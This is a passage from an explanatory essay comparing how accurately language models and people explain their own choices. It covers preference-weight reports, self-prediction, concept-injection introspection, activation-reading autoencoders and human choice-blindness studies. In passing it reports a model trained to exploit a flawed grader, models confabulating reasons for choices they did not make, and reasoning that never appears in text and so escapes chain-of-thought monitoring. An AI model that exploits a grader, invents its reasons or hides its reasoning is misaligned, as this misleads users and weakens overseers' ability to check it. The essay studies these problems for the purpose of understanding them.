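Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing the cause in advance. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to make decisions for 100 imaginary agents. (Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples.) Macbeth was always choosing between two flats, for instance, and Thor between two refrigerators. The options in each pair differed in five attributes, and each agent had a weight for each attribute, drawn at random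 from between −100 and +100. The agent chose the option with the higher score:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅

Here *x*₁ to *x*₅ are the option's attributes, adjusted to a common scale, and *w*₁ to *w*₅ are the agent's weights. The models were trained on 50 choices for each agent but were never given the weights.

Suppose Macbeth weights ceiling height at +80 and floor area at −40, and two flats differ only in these attributes. On a scale from 0 to 1, flat A has a floor area of 0.9 and a ceiling height of 0.3, while flat B has 0.4 and 0.5. Flat A scores −36 + 24 = −12 and flat B scores −16 + 40 = 24, so Macbeth chooses B. Most people would rather have more space. Random weights are useful because a model that guessed Macbeth's preferences from common sense would often be wrong.

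A model may not learn exactly the weights that its trainers intended. Plunkett and colleagues therefore had each model make 50 new choices for each agent, and used these to estimate the weights it was actually using. They did this by logistic regression, which finds the weights β that best fit the choices according to the formula

*P*(choose A) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* = β₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + … + β₅(*a*₅ − *b*₅)

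and *a* and *b* are the attributes of the two options. Imagine that a model chooses A 88% of the time when A's ceilings are 0.5 higher and everything else is equal. Then *d* is about 2, and the weight for ceiling height is 2 / 0.5 = 4. If the model chooses A only 27% of the time when A's area is 0.5 greater and everything else is equal, *d* is about −1 and the weight for area is −2. So ceiling height counts twice as much as area, and in the opposite direction, just as in the planted weights. Real pairs differ in all five attributes at once, and the regression separates their effects. The estimated weights had a correlation of 0.84 with the planted ones for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked.

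### Comparing the reports with the choices

The researchers then asked the models to imagine making a decision for each agent and to report how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without giving the decision. They did this in separate sessions, so the models couldn't work out their weights by looking back at their choices. For each agent, they averaged the answers to ten such requests.

These invented figures for Macbeth show how the comparison works:

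| Attribute | Weight estimated from choices | Weight the model reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling height | 80 | 60 |
| Floor area | −40 | 30 |
| Natural light | 20 | 20 |
| Quiet surroundings | −60 | −40 |
| Walkable neighbourhood | 50 | −20 |

The correlation between the model's reported weights and its true weights is about 0.52. The model is roughly right about ceilings, light and quiet, but it reports liking large flats when its choices show the opposite, and it is also wrong about the neighbourhood. Correlation ignores scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still have a correlation of 1.

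The actual correlations, across all the agents and attributes, were as follows:

| Reports compared with the weights estimated from choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted preferences, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted preferences, reported by the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody planted, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
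| The same, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which had never seen the agents' choices, could barely guess the weights, so common-sense guessing can't explain how well the fine-tuned models did. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the estimated weights. Some of the shortfall must come from error in the estimates, since 50 choices can't determine five weights exactly.

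Plunkett and colleagues trained the models in reporting by showing them the correct weights for half of the agents, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. After training, the reports accounted for about 55% of the variation. The training used the planted weights as the correct answers, but a model that recited those perfectly would score only 0.84 or 0.87, because its choices didn't follow them exactly. The best result they cite for people is about 0.80.

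The last two rows of the table cover 100 new agents for whom nobody had planted preferences. One task was to decide which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. Training the models to report planted weights also improved their reports of the weights they used for these new agents, though the test covered only the same kind of decision.

This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the weights were no longer random. A model might use the same general knowledge about Jean Valjean to choose his cereal and to describe what he cares about. The training might only have taught it to put such knowledge into numbers. To test this, researchers could have a second model predict the first model's weights, much as Mayne and colleagues compared a model's own explanations with those of other models.

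### From weights to the reason for one choice

A weight describes a general tendency, but someone asking for a reason usually wants to know about one decision. Flat B beat flat A by 36 points. Its higher ceilings contributed 16 points (a difference of 0.2 × a weight of 80), and its smaller area contributed 20 (0.5 × 40). Ceiling height has the larger weight, but area contributed more to this choice because the flats differed more in area. Even a model that could report its weights perfectly might give the less important reason if it always cited the attribute with the largest weight.

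The weights also don't show what happens inside the network, so even the people who plant a preference may not know how it will produce an answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced a model that other researchers had trained to score well with a flawed automatic grader, known to favor recipes containing chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The features connected with the grader's biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs, contributed more, apparently because training had made suggesting chocolate a habit. But suppressing the features for the grader's biases was enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

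Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspected. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's tastes, so their reports could come from stored knowledge rather than from inspecting the decision. An accurate stored description would still help the doctor in the earlier example, but it might be wrong in an unusual case where the model departed from its usual behavior.

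### Predicting oneself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested more directly whether models have access to facts about themselves that outsiders lack. They asked models about their own hypothetical answers. In a typical question, they gave the start of a sentence and asked what the second character of the model's continuation would be. In others, they asked whether the model would answer with an even number, or whether it would choose the option that brought in more money. The models had to reply without a chain of thought, and the researchers checked each prediction by giving the model the original prompt in a separate session.

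Without training, the models were about as accurate at predicting their own answers as always guessing the most common answer would be. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour and compared how well the two predicted the first model's answers. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match, even though that training included no facts about the new behaviour.

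*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that an advantage of this kind may arise because differences in the two models' training make it hard for one to learn about the other. The change in predictions after retraining is harder to explain this way, but it doesn't rule out the objection.

Even if the advantage is real, predicting an answer doesn't require identifying its cause. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might silently work out its answer and then read off the second character, which would give it access to the answer but not to the reasons for it. In principle, it could find a reason by predicting its answers to different versions of a question. If it could predict that it would recommend drugs for a patient of 79 and surgery for an otherwise identical patient of 49, it could correctly conclude that age mattered. But self-prediction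 worked only on simple tasks and failed on those that required a long answer, such as a story.

### Injected thoughts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted causes directly in the activations of Claude models. Activations are the numbers a network passes between its layers as it processes text. To find a pattern for "dust", Lindsey asked a model about dust, recorded its activations, and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, and asked whether it noticed one.

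At the best injection strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, before it had otherwise mentioned the word. In 100 trials with no injection, the publicly released models never claimed to notice one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. But most injection trials failed. In one, Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean", and the model denied noticing it in a reply that the injection had plainly affected: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

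The success rate was also much lower without the introduction. When researchers simply asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only two of 50 replies suggested it had recognised the injected concept. Users who ask for a reason don't normally begin by warning the model about a possible hidden influence.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking someone why they said something. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally replied that it was an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier internal state. This is some of the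 best evidence that an explanation can depend on traces of earlier computation. It also shows that relying on those traces can produce a false explanation, because the model claimed to have intended a word that Lindsey had inserted.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the injection trials show, because a model that says "yes" may have noticed only that something is odd. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when "manipulated prompt" was also an available answer, the models failed to distinguish these trials from real injections. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used, which might do better.

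The original 20% is harder to attribute to a general sense of oddity, because those replies also had to name the concept. But Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard for introspection, under which the report must come from a representation *of* the internal state, not just from the state itself. A simple alarm could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number went too high, without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. Lindsey proposes a similar requirement and acknowledges that the experiments don't demonstrate it directly.

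Someone who wants to know the basis of an answer can set part of this dispute aside, since the alarm's message would be reliable evidence of tampering. The more serious limitation is that noticing "dust" among one's activations is a long way from knowing that dust changed one's answer. Training may make the noticing more reliable. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, about a tenth the size of Llama 3.1 70B, correctly named an injected concept that it hadn't met in training. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models were best at detecting injections when acting as the assistant they had been trained to be, and concluded that this ability comes largely from the training that follows pretraining. (Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.)

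### Reading explanations from activations

Since models are unreliable reporters of their own states, researchers have also trained separate models to do the reporting. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a pair of models. One turns an activation *h* into a passage of English. The other sees only the English and tries to reconstruct the activation, producing *ĥ*. Training rewards them for making the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small. The researchers measure success by

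fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means that it is perfect. The pairs scored 0.3 to 0.4 at the start of this training and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations mentioned a rabbit before the model began the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" throughout the description, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The second line then ended with the new rhyme instead of "rabbit" about half the time, so the description had captured something that influenced the poem.

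The method also helped find the cause of a real fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. It once replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user's first language was Russian, and they referred to Russian even before the word "vodka". Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced a Russian reply. These findings led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

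The descriptions can also be wrong. They often get the theme right but invent details, such as a king who never appears in a passage about his dynasty. The training rewards descriptions that are useful to the second model, whether or not they are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the describing model starts as a copy of the model it describes and shares its assumptions, so a plausible description may come from those assumptions rather than the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that when a description says a model believes it is being tested, the state behind it may represent only that the prompt looks artificial. The tests so far cannot distinguish between these two cases.

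Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, checked descriptions of a model's activations against a known cause. They adapted the hint test for a small model, Qwen3-8B, using black squares to mark the correct option in 30 questions and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen3-8B got the last question wrong, another model read a description of the activations at that question's black square and judged whether the hint had caused the error.

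Their improved version of the method made fewer false claims and did better on most of their tests, but not on this one. Longer training didn't help either. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. A description based on one run can mention that the model noticed the square, but showing that the square changed the answer requires comparing that run with one without it.

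This fits what Karvonen and colleagues found when similar tools did not help them predict the effects of edits to a prompt. They had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better ways to use the tools, but it found none. The tools did help discover what a model had been narrowly trained to do, so they may be more useful for suggesting possible causes than for confirming them.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

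When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it writes "Austin" without mentioning Texas. Lindsey and colleagues traced an intermediate step that represented Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". "Dallas" also influenced "Austin" directly, so the model combined a two-step inference with a shortcut, neither of which appears in its output.

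The more reasoning a model can do without writing, the less it needs to write down. Wang and colleagues (November 2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes a wider concern among researchers that written reasoning may become a less dependable way to oversee models as training changes and models grow.

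If developers keep improving pretraining, models may write down less of the basis for their answers, even without being trained to hide it. An older model might have had to write out how the 79-year-old patient's kidney results affect the choice of treatment before it could recommend drugs. A newer one might combine those results with her age internally and write only its recommendation. If the doctor asked why, the model would have no written reasoning to refer to.

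## People explaining their own choices

People asked why they chose something rarely have written reasoning to consult either. In their influential 1977 article *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices without remembering, or ever having known, what caused them.

### Stockings, cords and detergents

In a study presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by in a store examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the pair they thought was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

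Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment that closely resembles a hint test. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. When people got stuck, he casually brushed a cord so that it swung. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to one cord and swung it like a pendulum. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had helped.

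In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions, including one that asked them to name a detergent. Memorising "ocean–moon" was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of intended answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the word pairs, but almost never gave them as reasons. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

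About a third accepted that the words had probably affected them when the researchers suggested it. To judge these reports, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an awareness ratio for each answer. With groups of equal size, it is

awareness ratio = (people who report an influence) / (people who give the answer with the cue − people who give it without the cue)

Suppose 20 of 100 students answer "Tide" after the cue and 10 of 100 answer "Tide" without it. The cue then probably produced ten of the 20 answers. If 15 students say the cue influenced them, the ratio of reported to estimated influence is 150%. The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more people reported one than the cue could have affected. But about half of the students who gave a cued answer would have given it anyway, and for them "my mother uses Tide" may have been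 an accurate explanation.

People also cited things that made no difference. Some students read an extract from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby, and others read the same extract without its description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving they found the extract, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the extract's impact.

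Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice or feeling by consulting shared ideas about what would plausibly cause it. Their best evidence is that people who only heard an experiment described, or saw a different version of it, predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. If outsiders can produce the same explanations, the participants didn't need special access to their own minds to produce them. Lindsey and colleagues think something similar happened when Claude gave the textbook account of an addition it had done differently.

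### What the stockings don't show

A shopper can't observe a position effect in her own choice, because it appears only in the combined choices of many shoppers. Suppose she went along the row from left to right and the last pair felt slightly smoother. If she says so, she may be accurately reporting what persuaded her, without knowing that whichever pair came last would have felt smoother. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may have held off choosing the early pairs out of a habit of shopping around, in which case her explanation is incomplete rather than invented.

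*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tests for the wrong thing. It defines introspection as awareness of the decision process itself, and says people can be aware of that process without knowing what caused it. This may answer the study's challenge to introspection, but the shopper's stated reason is still no better a guide to what would have changed her choice.

Nisbett and Wilson made several concessions of their own. The factors they varied may have been necessary for a choice without being sufficient, so people may have been right that something else mattered more. Some shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. The studies also don't show that people could never report such influences accurately, for instance if someone had told them in advance to pay attention. And the researchers deliberately looked for situations in which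 they expected people to be wrong. (They turned out to be no better at predicting the influences than the participants were at reporting them.)

### Defending the wrong photograph

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group's explanations were wrong, but usually not that a particular person's was. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show this for individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

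People noticed only 46 of 354 photograph swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when everything they reported in later interviews is counted. They defended the wrong photograph with as much confidence, detail and emotion as they defended their real choices. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so these reasons can't have produced the choice. Others cited a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn face, apparently because they remembered something about the woman they had picked. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% thought they would have noticed such a swap. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

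People explained choices they hadn't made in much the same way as choices they had. This similarity raises the possibility that confabulation is normal, but doesn't establish it, because someone who can invent a convincing reason for a choice she didn't make may still report the real reason for one she did. It does mean that a listener can't tell invented reasons from real ones by how confident or detailed the explanation is.

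People may also notice more swaps than they report. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people, then told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pictures. They correctly identified 135 of the 206 swaps they hadn't clearly reported at the time, or about 65%. Their pupils also widened when they saw swapped pictures, including ones they didn't mention, which suggests surprise. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others assumed the swaps were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten people who reported no swaps in the first version said afterwards that they had given reasons for the pictures anyway.

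If they knew they hadn't chosen those pictures, they were making a case because someone had asked them to, rather than confabulating, since people who confabulate believe what they say. But most of this evidence comes from colour photographs. With black-and-white faces, people later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they hadn't reported at the time. That may underestimate how many they had noticed, because they also failed to identify nearly half of the face swaps they had reported. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to card tricks, where people might have other reasons for keeping quiet.

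Split-brain patients provide an even clearer case of confabulation. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of their brains to treat epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the half of one patient's brain that controlled speech, and a snowy scene to the other half. His left hand, which the other half controlled, pointed to a picture of a shovel. He explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The researchers knew that the snow had prompted the choice and that the speaking half hadn't seen it. His explanation shows how readily people can make up a reason when they don't know the real one, though few people have brains divided in this way.

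### The weights people report

More recent work suggests that people know a good deal about how they make ordinary choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of films, each described by nine attributes. The researchers waited until afterwards to ask how much each attribute had mattered. They then estimated the weights that best fitted each person's choices and correlated these with the weights the person had reported (the method that Plunkett and colleagues adapted for language models).

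To see whether outsiders could do as well, they showed other people all of someone's choices and paid them to work out that person's weights. These are the average correlations:

| Choices | People reporting their own weights | The same, without those who used only one attribute | Paid observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | Not tested |
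| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

The observers saw the choices, had the same common knowledge about homes and films, and had a financial motive, but they did worse than the people who made the choices. Nisbett and Wilson had used the same comparison to argue against introspection, but here the result was the opposite. This doesn't quite prove that people introspect, because someone might know from past experience that she hates small homes and use this to reconstruct her weights. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since people with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate.

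People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Some had relied on a single attribute, for instance, and others had counted every attribute they cared about equally. Only 35% to 47% identified their overall method correctly, although guessing would have been right about 17% of the time.

The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them.

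The choices were unusually easy to report on, though, because the researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the table of attributes listed nearly everything a person might respectably cite. They also randomised which home came first, so a slight preference for the home on the left would not have appeared among a person's nine weights. Someone with that preference could have scored a perfect correlation without knowing about it. The stocking study tested whether people knew about an influence that nobody would offer as a reason. People could easily do badly on that test and still be good at ranking the influences they would offer, which is what this study measured.

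Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making*, tested 727 people on 11 well-known biases and found correlations of 0.3 to 0.45 between how much a bias affected people and how much they thought it affected them. So people have some awareness even of influences they wouldn't defend, but even at a correlation of 0.45, their reports account for only about 20% of the variation in those influences. Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Introspecting visual biases*, report that people can successfully introspect on three classic biases in perception, which psychologists widely assume to be inaccessible.

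*Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of parents choosing between schools, is less encouraging. The average correlation between the importance parents gave each factor and its weight in their choices was only 0.39. This correlation compares parents with one another on each factor, rather than the factors within one parent's decision, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.80. But the researchers also calculated that 16% of the decisions would have been different if parents had used the weights they stated.

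### What giving reasons is for

People explain their choices even though they sometimes misidentify the causes. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue, most fully in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), that people give reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, so a good stated reason is one that the listener will accept. They argue that people evaluate others' reasons to avoid being easily misled.

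If this account is right, people should be lazy about their own arguments and demanding about other people's. Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues, including Mercier and Johansson, tested this in 2016 by adapting the photograph trick. They asked people to give arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then showed them one of their own arguments as if someone else had written it. More than half of those who didn't notice it was their own rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong. Groups also do far better than individuals on some logic puzzles. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, about one in ten people solved a puzzle alone, compared with about three quarters of groups who discussed it.

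These results are good evidence about how people argue, but they don't show that people explain their own choices only to persuade. Morris's participants had nobody to persuade when they reported their weights, and many reported them accurately.

Fiery Cushman argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that invented reasons can be useful. People often act from habit, instinct or custom, then work out what beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and adopt them. Suppose a woman always walks home by the longer road because her mother did. When asked why, she decides it must be because the road is better lit. The lighting didn't produce her habit, but she may now choose well-lit roads in unfamiliar cities. If the custom arose because the road really was safer, she has learned something useful from it.

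Choice-blindness experiments offer some support for Cushman's account of how invented reasons work. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly reversed some of the answers people gave to a political survey. People who accepted a reversed answer tended to move towards it, and the shift was still present a week later. It was considerably larger among people who had been asked to give arguments for the answer, which suggests that constructing the reasons made a difference. In Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), *The right face at the wrong place*, seeming to reach a face by the wrong movement led people to reject it even though they had wanted it, and this also changed their later preferences. Grassi and colleagues suspect that such shifts often come from people who were unsure, knowingly changed their minds and later forgot. Even if Cushman is right about how invented reasons work, these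 experiments don't show that they are useful, because the false answers came from an experimenter and contained no wisdom to extract.

Victoria McGeer and Richard Moran are more interested in what a speaker commits to by giving a reason. Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), points out that if someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally think about the weather, not your own mind. You answer by making up your mind, and you are then answerable for the belief. McGeer argues that people learn to explain themselves by learning what others will expect of them afterwards, and then regulate their behaviour to meet those expectations. A manager who explains that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience knows that her colleagues will object if she later hires someone with less.

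The case for this view rests mostly on philosophical argument and on familiar practices such as objecting to hypocrisy, but there is some related experimental evidence. In 1992 Chris Ann Dickerson and colleagues asked swimmers questions that reminded them of their own wasteful showers, then asked them to sign a poster urging people to take shorter ones. These swimmers went on to take shorter showers than swimmers who had neither answered the questions nor signed the poster. But the signers were advocating a principle, not explaining a past choice, so the experiment supports only part of the account.

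Cushman's and McGeer's accounts make people's explanations harder to test, because stating a reason can change a person's later behaviour to match it. If the manager says that she cares about experience, and her next ten decisions fit, she may have been right about the first decision, or she may have started to care about experience only when she said so.

### People and AI systems, point by point

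| Point of comparison | Evidence about people | Evidence about AI systems | Do the tests match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective citation | Stockings, Maier's cords | Hint tests | Fairly well |
| Confabulation | Swapped photographs | False statements about the model's earlier choice | Only partly, as the model can often reread its choice |
| Self-knowledge | Reported and estimated weights for homes and films | Reported and estimated weights for imaginary agents | Closely in method, less so in what they measure |
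| Binding later behaviour | Effects of false choices and public statements | Persistence of a model's earlier answers | Only partly, as the time spans differ |
| Accountability | Everyday practice | Responsibility of developers and users | No common test |
| Retesting | Repeated choices by someone who remembers them | Fresh sessions | No |

Both people and models leave out influences that they wouldn't offer as good reasons. Maier's participants and the models in hint tests often failed to mention a cue that had changed their answers. The order of multiple-choice options can influence models much as the position of stockings influenced people. But Maier's hint helped people find a correct solution, whereas many hints for models point to wrong answers. Neither kind of test shows whether the speaker was choosing a representative reason to suit a particular listener, as in the conversations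 about Billy's party. Researchers could test that by having people and models explain the same choice to listeners who know different things.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested both people and AI models for choice blindness. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses, and on four of 20 trials the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. They detected only 9% of the swaps. Wu then asked 15 models to choose between two such responses, told them that they had preferred the one they had rejected, and asked why. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

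Most of the models did better than the people, but the models' original answers and reasons were still in the conversation, whereas the people had no written record of their choices. When the models' first replies contained only their choices, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate for false statements rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly easier to mislead, while six still detected nearly every false statement. An even closer comparison with the people would remove all trace of the earlier choice from the text, but then the model would have no way to remember it.

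*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports an experiment that nobody could run on people. The researchers repeatedly sampled a model's choice from the same starting point, so that chance produced different choices, and then asked for explanations. The explanations changed to fit the choice. In a control, the researchers gave the model a secret choice and a reason for it in advance, and the model reported that reason. So a model can report a reason that is available to it, but it can also justify a choice made at random.

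Tests of self-knowledge look almost identical for people and models, and the best-known correlations are higher for people, at 0.80 or more for choices about homes, compared with about 0.5 for models before any training in reporting. But Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and averaged the results, while Plunkett and colleagues calculated one correlation across all their imaginary agents. The nearest equivalents for people are the regression coefficients across everyone, which were 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films, so the gap is smaller than it looks. People were also reporting on choices they had just made and could remember, whereas the models reported how they weighed each attribute in sessions that contained no choices.

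A model sticks to a stated reason less reliably than a person does, and mostly within a single conversation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model was more likely to keep its earlier answer if it could see that answer. When the researchers presented the answer as another model's, the effect disappeared, and the model changed its mind about as often when it saw the answer (33.2%) as when it didn't (31.3%). This looks rather like a person standing by her word, but the models in Wu's study typically gave up their original choice about 91% of the time when users told them the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider.

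A model has no access to what it said in an earlier session unless the software supplies it. GPT-5.2 couldn't refer to its earlier statement when it swerved to save the four women, so it wasn't breaking its word in the way a person would have been. Developers can train models to follow the rules they state, as Pres and colleagues did, but then the commitment comes from the developer. A person usually keeps to a stated reason because she remembers it and other people will hold her to it.

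Accountability depends on the person who gave an explanation still being there later to answer for it. If a manager gives a false reason for rejecting someone, her colleagues can reproach her, and a court may hold her or her employer liable. Nobody can usefully reproach a model in a session that has ended. People can hold its developer or the company using it responsible instead, but neither wrote the explanation, and they may not know whether it is true.

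Models are much easier to retest than people. A hiring manager who sees a second applicant identical to the first except for the degree will remember the first, and may realise what the tester is looking for. Johansson and colleagues recalculated their results without the trials that came after a participant first noticed the manipulation, because people became suspicious. With a model, a tester can start a fresh session for each version of the question and repeat it hundreds of times. This makes errors in the model's explanations easier to find, though it doesn't make the explanations more accurate.

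### Is AI held to a double standard?

People seem to expect more explanation from algorithms than from one another. The psychology writer Emma Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think the reason is that we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue on similar grounds that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. They review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, and conclude that AI is in some respects no worse, or only a little worse. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument like this:

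1. People who make decisions are no more transparent than opaque AI systems.
2. If that is right, critics are wrong to worry that such systems ought to be more transparent.
3. So critics are wrong to worry about this.

The experiments with people only partly support the first premise. People can be completely unaware that an item's position influenced their choice, but they can also report how much weight they gave to each attribute in a list more accurately than an observer who has seen all their choices can infer it. Whether an AI system can report the basis of its choices as accurately depends on the system and the kind of choice, so the evidence does not support a general claim either way.

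Hill rejects the second premise. It does look weak, because two decision makers can be equally opaque and both need to improve. If a hospital discovered that its surgeons' notes were as unreliable as its software's explanations, it would have reason to worry about the notes as well as the software. The premise is more plausible as a complaint about someone who rejects an algorithm for being opaque and then gives the same decision to a person who is just as hard to understand.

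In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in two kinds of situation. The differences already described offer some support for this. A manager's colleagues can hold her to the reason she gave, whereas a model's stated reason may have no effect on its next decision. One model may also make decisions for thousands of organisations, so an influence missing from its explanations can affect far more people than one manager's bias.

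*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that we can demand transparency without a double standard, because an opaque decision can threaten a person's autonomy whether a human or a machine makes it. This doesn't mean that anyone needs to see the whole mechanism.

Holding people and AI systems to the same standard can still require different work. Suppose a hiring committee tends to favour the last candidate it interviews, and a program tends to favour the last application in the file. Either way, the rejected candidates deserve to know that the order mattered. The committee can't repeat its interviews in a different order with no memory of the first round, but the program's developer can shuffle sample applications and run the program again before anyone applies.
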